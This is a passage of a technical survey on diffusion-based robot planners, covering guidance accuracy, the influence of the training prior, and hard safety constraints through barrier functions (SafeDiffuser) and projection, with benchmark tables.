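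The three rules agree at the end of denoising, when only one clean plan is left. Before that, the exact score exceeds the average score by roughly half the variance of the possible scores, as long as they don't differ much. Multiplying the objective by a guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies the average by $\alpha$ but the variance by $\alpha^2$, so the approximation gets worse as the scale rises. Lu and colleagues found this pattern in a two-dimensional test problem, where exact guidance had its clearest advantage at high scales. This matters for safety penalties because the obvious way to make one stricter is to raise the scale.

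### Training a network for the exact correction

The expectation in the exact score has no general closed form. The survey *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) calls approximating such guidance terms the main computational bottleneck. Lu and colleagues train a separate network $f$ to estimate it, using a method they call contrastive energy prediction:

1. Take a group of clean samples and compute the objective $\mathcal J$ for each.
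2. Add the same level of noise to all of them.
3. Let the network give each noisy sample a number, and turn $e^f$ into shares that add up to one.
4. Adjust the network until its shares match the shares that $e^{\mathcal J}$ gives to the clean samples.

The network only has to learn how samples' scores differ, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gradient. If the network were large enough and trained on unlimited data, its gradient would be exactly the guidance the formula requires.

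In their reinforcement learning tests, Lu and colleagues guided single actions, not whole plans. Their method averaged 86.6 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with the 75.3 they list for Diffuser. That gap alone isn't evidence for exact guidance, because the two systems differ in many other ways and a diffusion policy without exact guidance reached 86.3 by choosing among 50 candidate actions. The results are more favorable in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. Exact guidance scored 78.3 there, and the best competitor scored 74.2.

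This accuracy makes objectives harder to swap, because each new one needs its own guidance network. In one experiment with images, Lu and colleagues wrote a formula for how close a picture's overall hue was to a target color. Although the formula fits on one line, they trained three networks to do the steering, one each for red, green and blue.

Even exact guidance depends on more than the objective's formula, because the expectation also depends on which clean plans are likely under the prior. Retraining the prior therefore changes the correct guidance even if the objective stays the same. Changing the scale also changes the guidance, but not proportionally. In the obstacle example, the exact score for a scale of 2 is $\log((1+e^8)/2)=7.31$, while doubling the exact score for a scale of 1 gives 6.65. Someone who audits a written objective sees only how it scores finished plans, which is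 just one of the factors that determine the guidance during denoising.

### Can a better algorithm make guidance exact?

According to *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024), no algorithm can do posterior sampling quickly for every prior and objective. Posterior sampling means drawing a sample that fits both a diffusion model and a noisy measurement of some of the sample's entries. For a planner, this is the same as adding a penalty on squared distance, the form used in Diffuser's contact formula.

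Gupta and colleagues' proof uses a one-way function $f$, a kind of function that cryptography depends on because it is easy to compute but hard to invert. They construct a prior over pairs $(s,f(s))$. It is easy to produce a pair by picking $s$ at random and computing $f(s)$, but producing a pair with a prescribed second half requires inverting $f$. They encode the pairs so that a neural network of moderate size can represent every denoising step, which makes unguided sampling from this prior fast. A fast guided sampler would be able to invert $f$ quickly, contradicting the assumption that $f$ is one-way.

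The simple method of drawing unguided samples until one fits the measurements does work, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues show that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no general method can do much better. This limit also applies to particle methods, which denoise many samples at once and keep the promising ones. They become exact as the number of particles goes to infinity, but they can need an impractically large number.

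How hard the problem is depends on the shape of the objective, as Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, found. The easy case is a linear objective, which multiplies each entry $x_k$ of the plan by a fixed weight $v_k$ and adds up the results. Write $a$ for $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}$, the factor by which adding noise of level $\sigma$ shrinks the clean plan. The exact guided gradient is then

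$$\nabla\log p_\sigma\big(x+\sigma^2v/a\big)+v/a,$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the prior with noise added. The first term is the prior's own gradient, evaluated at a shifted point. The second is a constant pull in the direction of the weights. A sampler that adds a pull along $v$ but leaves out the shift is inexact even for this simplest of objectives.

Sampling with a penalty on squared distance is hard even when the penalty involves only one weighted sum of the entries. Moitra and colleagues prove this using the classic problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Their prior gives every possible split the same probability, and the objective penalizes the squared difference between the totals. If a balanced split exists, the penalty moves nearly all the probability to balanced splits, so an efficient sampler would solve a problem that computer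 scientists believe has no efficient solution. Rewarding squared distance is easier, provided that only a few directions count, but planners usually penalize distance from a goal or a limit.

These results concern the worst case. Robot recordings don't contain cryptographic puzzles, and the penalties in the splitting proof have exponentially large coefficients. Moitra and colleagues leave open the possibility of an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the penalty, though they think it unlikely. The results do rule out a general guarantee, so a developer can't infer from good sampling on one objective that the sampler will be accurate on the next.

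Some methods converge to the exact distribution if they run long enough. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes a search that branches during denoising and passes the scores of finished samples back to the earlier branches. The search is used to design crystals, a task that allows more time for search than controlling a robot that replans after every action.

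### When guidance pushes plans off the data

During guided denoising, the prior pulls the plan towards trajectories like those in the training data, and the guidance term pushes it towards high scores. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026), a paper on automated bidding, writes the denoising step as a sum of these two forces and random noise. If the guidance is too strong or points the wrong way, the plan ends up where the denoising network had few training examples, and the network may be unable to correct this off-data drift. The finished plan can pass through a wall or require a movement that the robot can't make. Strong gradients from safety constraints can have the same effect, which *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) calls "manifold rupture".

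In *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, Lee and Choi (2025) trace the drift to the difference between the exact gradient and the gradient of the average score. They prove that for some noisy plans this difference is at least proportional to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the table, so making a plan four times as long doubles the lower bound. The proof shows that such plans exist, but not how often a planner encounters them or how large the difference usually is.

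Their repair, LoMAP, requires no training. After each guided step it does the following:

1. Estimate the clean plan from the current noisy one.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. Add noise to those recordings until they are as noisy as the current plan.
4. Find the main directions in which they differ from one another, keeping enough of them to explain 99% of the variation.
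5. Project the current plan onto the space that these directions span.

LoMAP improved every benchmark average that Lee and Choi report for Diffuser. The hierarchical planner in the last row uses one diffusion model to choose intermediate goals and a second to plan the movements between them.

| Task | Without LoMAP | With LoMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, fixed goal, average | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Maze2D, new goal each episode, average | 129.4 | 138.9 |
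| Locomotion, average | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| AntMaze, Diffuser | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| AntMaze, hierarchical planner | 55.3 | 86.7 |

The largest gains came in AntMaze, where plans are long and the robot has many joints. This fits the theory that drift grows with the size of the plan. Lee and Choi also checked directly for maze plans that pass through walls, and LoMAP produced fewer of them than Diffuser.

However, inexact reward gradients are probably not the whole explanation. In the wall test the planner received only a start and a goal, which Diffuser normally sets by overwriting entries in the plan, without any reward gradient. Gupta and colleagues class overwriting as another approximation to conditional sampling. A goal swap can therefore cause infeasible plans even when the goal is just a pair of coordinates and there is no guidance scale to set incorrectly.

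Projection keeps the plan close to combinations of a few similar recordings, so a new objective that calls for an unfamiliar movement may lose part of its effect at every step. Rare plans are still possible if similar recordings exist. Lee and Choi show examples in which they deliberately guided plans towards rarely recorded regions of a maze. Without LoMAP, some of the paths were infeasible, while with LoMAP the planner found shortcuts that it could follow.

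Choosing among unguided plans avoids the gradient but doesn't ensure the chosen plan is feasible. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* points out that a high-scoring candidate may begin with a step that is impossible from the robot's current state. The score measures how desirable the plan is in the long run, so feasibility needs a separate check.

### Rewards with several peaks or without a gradient

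A feasible plan may still score poorly on the new objective. The gradient only shows how to improve the current plan, so the sampler can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one elsewhere. Some rules have no useful gradient. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) includes tasks designed around both problems.

In one task, a planner has to pick up gold in a maze before going to its goal. The true objective depends only on the plan's closest approach to the gold. Jeon and colleagues compute the gradient from a smoother substitute, the sum of the distances to the gold over all steps of the plan. The substitute also rewards staying near the gold, which the task doesn't ask for. They use the true objective only to choose among the finished candidate plans. An auditor could read both formulas but would also need to know which one is used to steer the plan and which one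 is used to make the final choice.

The planner searches in two stages. It first generates a varied set of plans, using a force that pushes them apart. In the second stage, it picks a random point in each plan, keeps everything before that point, adds some noise to the rest and denoises it again with guidance. It then selects the best plan in the resulting tree. The table compares this search with Diffuser and with a simpler method that draws many plans and keeps the best. Higher scores are better.

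| Task | Diffuser | Best of many plans | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in the maze, fixed goal | 6.8 | 21.1 | 43.7 |
| Gold in the maze, new goal each episode | 8.8 | 44.9 | 72.4 |
| Robot arm, blocks to given targets | 36.4 | 45.6 | 49.1 |
| Robot arm, a wide lower peak and a narrow higher one | 31.1 | 35.7 | 66.8 |
| AntMaze, goals reached | 1.5 | 61.3 | 66.1 |

In the robot-arm and AntMaze tests, Diffuser sampled only one plan while the other methods sampled between 6 and 256, so "best of many plans" is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, tree search helped only a little with given targets and in AntMaze. It nearly doubled the score on the arm task with two peaks, where the other methods tended to stack the blocks at the lower peak. Almost all of this gain came from the second stage, since the score was still 66.6 without the force that pushes plans apart.

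Jeon and colleagues also prove a result about where guidance should start, using an idealized objective with a narrow peak among plans that the data support and a wide peak away from them. Guidance that starts from pure noise ends up at the wide peak, but guidance that starts from a slightly noised version of an unguided plan reaches the narrow one.

The maze experiments also show that a new objective may need a different guidance scale, even on the same map with the same prior. The best scale varied with the position of the gold, because the prior prefers the shortest path and some positions are further from that path than others. A scale that works well for one objective may therefore be too weak for the next. Finding the right scale takes trial runs, and the tree search needs more computation than ordinary guidance.

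### The weight of the prior

Suppose now that the sampler is perfect. The prior still limits what the objective can do, because the formula multiplies the two together. In the shortcut example, the safe detour had a prior probability of 0.1. If the recordings almost never include the detour, that probability might be one in a million. A penalty of 5 on the shortcut then has practically no effect:

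$$\frac{0.999999\times e^{-5}}{0.999999\times e^{-5}+0.000001}=0.99985.$$

The robot still takes the shortcut 99.985% of the time. More generally, if the detour has prior probability $q$, then bringing the probability of the shortcut down to $\varepsilon$ takes a penalty of

$$c=\log\frac{1-q}{q}+\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term offsets the prior and the second provides the safety margin.

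| Prior probability of the detour | Shortcut taken under a penalty of 5 | Penalty for even odds | Penalty for a 0.1% chance of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 87% | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.000001 | 99.985% | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| 0 | 100% | None is enough | None is enough |

These penalties are for a guidance scale of 1. At Diffuser's usual scale of 0.1, reaching even odds in the third row would require a penalty of 138.

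Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, state the principle behind these numbers. Among all distributions $Q$ over plans, the reweighted one is the best compromise between a high score and closeness to the prior. It maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{Q}[\mathcal J(\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior. Moving all the probability to the one-in-a-million detour costs at least $\log(1{,}000{,}000)=13.8$ in divergence. Avoiding a penalty of 5 gains at most 5, so the best compromise leaves almost all the probability on the shortcut.

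The maximization covers only distributions that give no probability to plans the prior rules out. Exact reweighting multiplies each plan's prior probability by a finite number, so a plan that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its score. This support limit still applies under a hard constraint. If $h$ is zero for every plan that takes the shortcut and $p$ is zero for every plan that takes the detour, their product is zero everywhere and there is no distribution to sample from.

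Measuring closeness to the prior differently would remove the limit. Moitra and colleagues compare reweighting with Wasserstein alignment, which moves each sample towards a higher reward but penalizes the distance moved. In their example, the prior has two equal clusters centered on −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. Reweighting shifts probability from the left cluster to the right one. Wasserstein alignment moves a sample at −2 to 0, halfway between the clusters, where the prior's density is about 3% of its peak. For a planner, the clusters could be the two ways around an obstacle, and the halfway point could lie inside it. When a method can go beyond the prior, the prior no longer provides evidence that the resulting plans are feasible.

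A trained diffusion model probably gives no plan a probability of exactly zero, because each denoising step draws from a Gaussian, which covers every possible table. But for most purposes, a tiny probability is as bad as zero. If the detour had a prior probability of $10^{-50}$, raising it to even odds would take a penalty of about 115.

The recordings are only a rough guide to what the prior can produce. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on paths that were all straight, and it generated V-shaped paths by joining two of them where they crossed. The prior may therefore be able to produce a safe detour or a dangerous maneuver even if neither was recorded.

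It is also hard to measure how likely the detour is under the prior. If 1,000 unguided plans contain no detour, its probability could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, so the penalty needed for even odds could be anything from about 5.8 upwards. If the probability were one in a million, someone would have to draw about 690,000 plans for an even chance of seeing one detour.

### Building towers without an objective

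Without a guidance term, the planner does whatever the prior makes likely. Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser on block stacking. For the task of building the tallest possible tower, they sampled directly from the prior, so that Diffuser would imitate the program that had generated the demonstrations. It built towers without guidance because it had learned to do so from the demonstrations, and it scored higher than it did when guidance made it stack the blocks in a given order.

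The logarithm of the reweighted distribution is $\log p(\tau)+\mathcal J(\tau)$ plus a constant, so the prior acts like a second objective. When $\mathcal J$ is zero, $\log p$ remains, and in this experiment it favored plans that stack blocks. The planner has no separate tower-building goal that someone could delete, because the tendency to stack is part of the same weights that make its movements realistic.

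This weakens the claim that people can correct a diffusion planner by changing only its objective. Deleting the guidance term removes the user's goal, but it doesn't stop the robot or make its behavior neutral. To make the robot leave the blocks alone, a user would have to penalize stacking strongly enough to outweigh the demonstrations, and the prior would have to contain plausible plans that leave them alone. A stop command therefore has to act outside the sampler, for example by preventing the robot from carrying out the plan.

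The experiment is an extreme case, since its recordings come from a program built to stack blocks. In Maze2D, neither the recordings nor the unguided plans favor a particular destination. How purposeful a planner is without guidance depends on how consistently the recorded behavior serves one purpose. People can at least observe this by running the prior without guidance, although a limited number of runs will miss rare behavior.

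### The case for a strong prior

Defenders of diffusion planners can reply that resistance to the objective is often an advantage. Conventional planners search for the actions that score best according to a learned model of the world. Janner and colleagues say that a powerful search tends to exploit the model's errors and find plans that resemble adversarial examples, inputs that fool a neural network. They designed Diffuser so that planning stays close to sampling realistic trajectories. When they used Diffuser only as a world model inside a conventional planner, it did no better than random. This suggests that accurate prediction alone wasn't the reason for Diffuser's success, though it doesn't measure how many bizarre plans the prior blocks.

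The prior makes unusual plans unlikely whether they are dangerous or safe. Suppose a bizarre plan has a prior probability of one in a billion, and an error in the objective raises its score by 10 compared with ordinary plans. After reweighting, its probability is still only about one in 45,000. But a safe detour with a prior probability of one in a million and the same advantage of 10 has a probability of only about 2%. The prior therefore protects people from a wrong objective when the recordings are safe, but when the recordings are unsafe, it also makes it harder for a correct objective to steer the planner toward safe plans.

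The balance between the recordings and the new objective depends on how the difference in the plans' scores, multiplied by the guidance scale, compares with the logarithm of their prior odds. If the scaled difference is much smaller, the planner mostly does what the recordings did. If it is much larger, the planner follows the objective, including any errors in it, and a learned score has more errors for the sampler to exploit. The transition is abrupt. If the prior odds of a detour are one in a million, raising the penalty on the shortcut from 11.5 to 16.1 cuts the share of plans that take the shortcut from 91% to 9%. A developer who tested penalties of 2, 4 and 6 would see almost no effect and might conclude that the penalty didn't work.

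All these figures assume exact sampling. In practice, guidance becomes less accurate as it gets stronger, and overcoming a strong prior takes strong guidance. Plans are therefore most likely to drift away from the training data, and the prior is least reliable at preventing bizarre ones, when a user forces the planner towards a rare detour. Adding safe detours to the recordings is often better. If that raised the detour's prior probability from one in a million to one in ten, the penalty needed for even odds would fall from 13.8 to 2.2. But it would also mean retraining the prior, which swapping objectives was supposed to avoid.

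## How can a safety constraint be built into the sampling steps?

Raising the penalty for violations does not reliably enforce a safety rule, because some chance of a violation always remains and strong guidance pushes plans away from the training data. Another approach uses the prior and the objective to compute each denoising step, then corrects the step so that the finished plan obeys the rule. The best-known method of this kind, SafeDiffuser, is based on barrier functions, which control engineers use for problems such as keeping a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

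### Barrier functions in ordinary control

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. To make the safe states invariant, an engineer writes a barrier function $b(x)$, which is non-negative exactly on those states. For a car, $b$ could be the distance to the car ahead minus the shortest acceptable distance. Under Nagumo's theorem, the minimum requirement is that $b$ must not be falling when it equals zero. On its own, this requirement doesn't restrict the controller until the car reaches the limit, when its commands may have to change abruptly. Some earlier barrier methods instead never let $b$ fall at all, so the car could never move closer to the one ahead.

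The condition proposed by Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, lies between the two. It limits how fast $b$ may fall:

$$\dot b\ge-\alpha(b),$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(b)=\rho b$ with a fixed gain $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.5 per second and the car has 40 meters to spare, the gap may shrink by up to 20 meters per second. With 4 meters to spare, the limit is 2 meters per second, and at zero the gap may not shrink at all. The inequality also works from outside the safe set. There $b$ is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and $b$ has to rise, which brings the system back towards safety.

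To apply the condition, a safety filter takes the command $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the ordinary controller proposes and finds the closest command that satisfies the inequality. If the system moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+B(x)u$, the filter solves

$$\min_u\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla b(x)^\top\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\ge-\rho\,b(x).$$

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the filter in this form. The filter is a quadratic program: it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. Computers can solve small quadratic programs very quickly. If the proposed command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Ames and colleagues' cruise control treats the driver's chosen speed as a soft constraint and the safe distance as a hard one, so the car drops below that speed when the two conflict.

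The guarantee requires that every state have at least one available command that satisfies the inequality. A car with weak brakes may have no such command in some states, and then the engineer needs a different barrier function.

### Treating a denoising step as a movement

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) moved this condition from plan time into diffusion time. It treats the plan, rather than the robot, as the system that moves, since the plan changes a little with every denoising step. The barrier function applies separately to each state in the plan. Sampling starts from random noise, so some states almost certainly break the rule at first, and SafeDiffuser relies on the property that brings a system back into the safe set. The goal, which the paper calls finite-time diffusion invariance, is for every state in the plan to satisfy the rule from some denoising step until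 the end of sampling.

Each corrected step works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary denoising step, including its random noise, to get a tentative plan.
2. Subtract the previous plan and divide by the step length $\Delta$. This gives a proposed velocity $v_t$ for the state at each plan time $t$.
3. Solve a quadratic program for the closest velocities $u_t$ that satisfy the barrier condition.
4. Move the previous plan at the corrected velocities.

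The program is

$$\min_u\sum_t\|u_t-v_t\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla b(x_t)^\top u_t+\rho\,b(x_t)\ge0\ \text{ for every }t.$$

This is the control engineers' filter without $f$ and $B$, the terms that describe the robot. The prior's weights stay the same, and a user can change the rule by writing a new $b$.

### One state and one rule

Suppose the rule requires a coordinate $x$ to be at least 1, so $b(x)=x-1$. At some denoising step $x=0.2$, which makes $b=-0.8$. With a gain of 2, the condition on the velocity $u$ is $u+2b\ge0$, or $u\ge1.6$. The model outputs a velocity of 0.5, which is in the right direction but too slow, so the program returns 1.6, the closest permitted value. With a step length of 0.1, $x$ moves to 0.36 and the violation shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64.

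In the worst case, the model's updates never reduce the violation faster than the condition requires. The violation is then multiplied by 0.8 at every step. It is still about 0.086 after ten steps, and it approaches zero without reaching it.

The preprint dealt with this by relying on the noise in the sampler. If a state close to the boundary has a probability $p$ of jumping across it in one step, its probability of having crossed after $j$ steps is $1-(1-p)^j$. The theorem therefore promised safety only "with almost probability 1". In the conference version, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, added a safety margin, here called $m$, and changed the condition to

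$$\nabla b(x_t)^\top u_t+\rho\,\big(b(x_t)-m\big)\ge0.$$

The sampler's target is now slightly inside the safe set. In the example, a margin of 0.1 moves the target from 1 to 1.1.

| Denoising steps taken | $x$ without a margin | $x$ with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.738 | 0.805 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 1.003 |

Under the revised theorem, every state in the finished plan satisfies the rule if the margin is large enough for the starting violation and the number of steps. In this example, ten steps require a margin of at least 0.096.

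The theorem also requires small steps because its proof treats denoising as continuous movement. Suppose $x$ is safely at 1.5 and the model's output would move it down quickly. The condition permits a velocity of $-1$. A step of length 0.1 takes $x$ to 1.4, but a step of length 0.6 takes it to 0.9, which breaks the rule.

Someone also has to know the safety rule and write it as a differentiable function. A check for whether a car ran a red light has no gradient, so SafeDiffuser couldn't use that check, although Yang and colleagues' evolutionary search can. Even a differentiable rule can have a point where its gradient vanishes, such as the exact center of a round obstacle, and no velocity satisfies the condition at that point.

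The most important assumption is that the sampler can move each state freely. A control engineer's filter chooses among commands that the machine can carry out, whereas SafeDiffuser can shift the robot's position at one moment of the plan by any amount, regardless of its positions just before and after. Because of this freedom, the program nearly always has a solution, but the theorem covers only the rule $b$, not whether the robot can follow the plan.

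### Local traps

Enforcing the safety constraint from the start of sampling can leave part of a plan stuck at the edge of an obstacle. For example, in the early noise, most of the plan's states may happen to lie to the right of the obstacle while one lies to the left. Denoising pulls the stray state toward the others, but the barrier condition stops it from taking the direct path through the obstacle. It can then get stuck at the edge while its neighbors line up on the other side.

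Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. They define it as a state exactly on the boundary and more than a set distance from the state before it. Safety filters in ordinary control can also leave a system stuck, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies the undesired equilibria they create.

The version of SafeDiffuser described so far is the robust-safe diffuser. Xiao and colleagues designed two variants to avoid traps:

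- The relaxed-safe diffuser adds a slack variable $r$ to the barrier condition and a penalty of $r^2$ to the program. A weight $w$ determines how much the slack loosens the rule. In the maze experiments, $w$ is 100 until the last ten or so denoising steps and then drops to 0. States can therefore cross an obstacle early in sampling, but the rule is a hard constraint at the end.
- The time-varying-safe diffuser makes the obstacle grow during sampling. It replaces $b\ge0$ with $b-\sigma(i)\ge0$, where $\sigma$ depends on the denoising step $i$. At the start, $\sigma$ is so low that even the noisy plan satisfies the condition, and by the last step it has risen to zero, which restores the original rule. In the maze, the obstacle starts with almost no size. It reaches nearly its full size at the end, since the schedule stops at about 0.993 instead of 1.

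The relaxed-safe and time-varying diffusers reduced the number of traps but didn't eliminate them. In the maze test, every plan from the robust-safe diffuser had at least one trapped state, compared with 46% of plans from the relaxed-safe diffuser and 47% from the time-varying one. 17% of the relaxed-safe plans and 21% of the time-varying plans had two or more. The conference paper nevertheless lists both variants as free of local traps in its comparison of the methods.

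Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust-safe diffuser when all forbidden regions are convex (without dents) and any overlapping regions together form a convex shape. They reason that such regions create no traps. However, both obstacles in the maze test are convex, so unless they overlap, following this advice would mean using the variant that was trapped every time. Their alternative suggestion, to run all three variants and choose the best plan, is safer.

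### What the experiments found

The main test used the large maze from the Diffuser experiments. Xiao and colleagues added two obstacles that weren't in the training data, so recorded routes pass through them. The simple rule describes an ellipse:

$$b(x,y)=\Big(\frac{x-x_0}{a}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{y-y_0}{c}\Big)^2-1\ge0.$$

The complex rule replaces the squares with fourth powers, which gives a shape closer to a rectangle. Both functions equal $-1$ at the center of the obstacle and 0 at its edge. The table shows each rule's worst value in 100 test runs from the conference version, and the average scores from both versions. A score of 1 means performance equal to a reference expert's.

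| Method | Simple rule, worst value | Complex rule, worst value | Score, preprint | Score, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no rule | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.016 | 1.598 |
| Truncation | −0.0000001 | −0.759 | 0.754 | 1.577 |
| Gradient guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.502 | 0.384 |
| Robust-safe | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.770 | 1.519 |
| Relaxed-safe | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.762 | 1.557 |
| Time-varying-safe | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.806 | 1.543 |

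Gradient guidance produced some plans that went almost through the center of an obstacle, and its score was half of Diffuser's in the preprint and a quarter in the conference version. Xiao and colleagues applied the gradient only to states that were breaking a rule, pushing them towards the safe side. They explain that states kept re-entering the obstacles and that the repeated pushes disrupted the denoising. Starting to push slightly before a state reached the boundary didn't help. These results count against this kind of guidance but don't show that every soft penalty would fail, because the outcome also depends on the form of the penalty and the guidance scale.

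Truncation, which cuts a plan off at the limit, worked for the ellipse but not for the complex shape. The barrier methods satisfied both rules in every run. Their worst values in the preprint, which used no safety margin, were a few ten-millionths below zero, and Xiao and colleagues suspected numerical error. With a margin, the worst values were positive.

The preprint and the conference version differ on how much the barrier methods reduce the score. In the preprint, these methods scored 21% to 25% lower than Diffuser, but scores varied so much between runs that the loss is hard to estimate. In the conference version, they scored at most 5% lower. The newer figures are the ones to use, but the size of the change is a reason for caution. Diffuser's own score rose by more than half between the versions, although the worst rule values for the methods without barriers are identical in both.

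A safety result needs a performance score next to it, because plans can be safe but useless. For example, the invariant neural ODE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, satisfied the simple rule with a large margin of 14 but had a performance score of −0.025.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a walking robot and a hopping robot under a low roof, and a robot arm with limits on its joint angles. The complex rules in these tests depend on speed. For example, a robot's head must stay further below the roof when it is rising quickly. The table gives the conference version's results for the robust-safe diffuser.

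| Robot | Method | Simple rule, worst value | Complex rule, worst value | Score or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Diffuser | −9.375 | −4.891 | 0.346 |
| Walker | Gradient guidance | −0.575 | −0.326 | 0.208 |
| Walker | Robust-safe | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.312 |
| Hopper | Diffuser | −2.180 | −1.862 | 0.455 |
| Hopper | Gradient guidance | −0.894 | −0.524 | 0.478 |
| Hopper | Robust-safe | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.430 |
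| Arm | Diffuser | −0.057 | −0.065 | 0.650 |
| Arm | Gradient guidance | −0.050 | −0.053 | 0.800 |
| Arm | Robust-safe | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.925 |

Here gradient guidance removed most of the violation for the walker and more than half for the hopper, but it still broke every rule in at least one run. The robust-safe diffuser's performance fell slightly on the walker and hopper but rose on the arm, possibly because staying within the joint limits prevented collisions in the simulator.

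The extra computation was considerable at first. In the maze, solving the quadratic program raised the time per denoising step from about 0.007 seconds to 0.106. Over 256 steps, that is about 27 seconds per plan instead of 2. The conference version offers two remedies:

- A formula replaces the numerical solver and brings the time back to 0.007 seconds per step. It handles only the two rules that are closest to being broken, or broken worst, so a third rule gets no correction in that step.
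- Correcting only the last ten steps takes 0.011 seconds per step on average. Three steps would have been enough in the maze, but correcting only the last one left violations.

Even so, Xiao and colleagues consider diffusion planning in general too slow for real robots. *MA-SafeDiffuser*, by Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, extends the construction to several agents, whose plans must jointly satisfy the safety rules.

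### Projection

A simpler way to impose a hard constraint is to replace an unsafe plan with the nearest safe one. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) does this after every sampling step. If $C$ is the set of plans that satisfy all the constraints, the projection of a plan $x$ is

$$\mathcal P_C(x)=\arg\min_{y\in C}\|y-x\|^2.$$

In the one-coordinate example, projection moves $x$ from 0.2 to 1 in one step, whereas the barrier condition moves it to 0.36. The two methods agree if the step length times the gain equals 1. For example, a step of 0.5 at the corrected velocity of 1.6 takes $x$ from 0.2 to 1. We can therefore think of the barrier method as a gradual projection, with the gain setting how gradual it is.

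Each barrier correction needs only the rule's value and slope at the current states, while projection has to find the nearest point in the whole permitted set. That search is easy for a box or a ball but can be a hard optimization problem if the set has holes or dents. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* reduces the work by starting each search from an earlier solution. Huang and colleagues used projection to enforce limits on a four-legged robot's joint angles, where the permitted range is simple.

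A soft penalty doesn't reach the limit at all if the prior pulls the other way. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centered on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(1-x)^2$ whenever $x$ is below 1. The most likely value of $x$ is then

$$x=\frac{4\times0.2+\lambda}{4+\lambda}.$$

That is 0.6 for $\lambda=4$ and 0.92 for $\lambda=36$, and it stays below 1 for every finite $\lambda$.

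Enforcing a hard constraint by projection also samples from the wrong distribution. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and $x$ must be at least 1. Exact sampling under the constraint would draw only from the 16% of the curve that satisfies it, with an average of about 1.53. Projecting finished samples instead moves the other 84% to exactly 1, so the average is only about 1.08. For a robot, most plans would run along the edge of the forbidden region. Correcting the plan during sampling lets later denoising steps smooth it out, and Xiao and colleagues got smoother paths by correcting the last ten steps instead of only the last one. But neither method replaces unsafe plans with safe ones that are already likely under the prior. In the shortcut example, the sampler would bend the shortcut around the danger and wouldn't necessarily switch to the detour.

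Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, constrain the distribution of plans more directly. They use constrained Langevin sampling, a form of gradient-guided random search, to add the constraints to a pretrained model without retraining it.

The term "barrier function" is used for both hard and soft constraints. *CoBL-Diffusion* (Mizuta and Leung, 2024) turns the barrier condition into a reward and uses its gradient for guidance, which makes the constraint a soft penalty. It applies the condition in plan time, as control engineers do. The model generates only the robot's commands, and a formula for the robot's motion gives the resulting states. Each plan is therefore consistent with that formula, which SafeDiffuser doesn't ensure. The planner has a low collision rate around moving pedestrians but doesn't guarantee avoiding them. Because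 the states are computed from the commands, the sampler can't set a goal by overwriting the last state.

### Giving the planner a cost budget

All these methods need a rule that applies to individual states. Some safety requirements concern a whole trajectory instead, such as a limit on the total time a robot spends in a hazardous area. Offline safe reinforcement learning usually gives each step a cost and sets a budget $l$ for the total cost $C(\tau)$. The ideal distribution is then

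$$p^*(\tau\mid l)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,\mathbb I[C(\tau)\le l]\,\exp(\lambda R(\tau)),$$

where $\mathbb I$ is 1 for plans within the budget and 0 for all others, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward.

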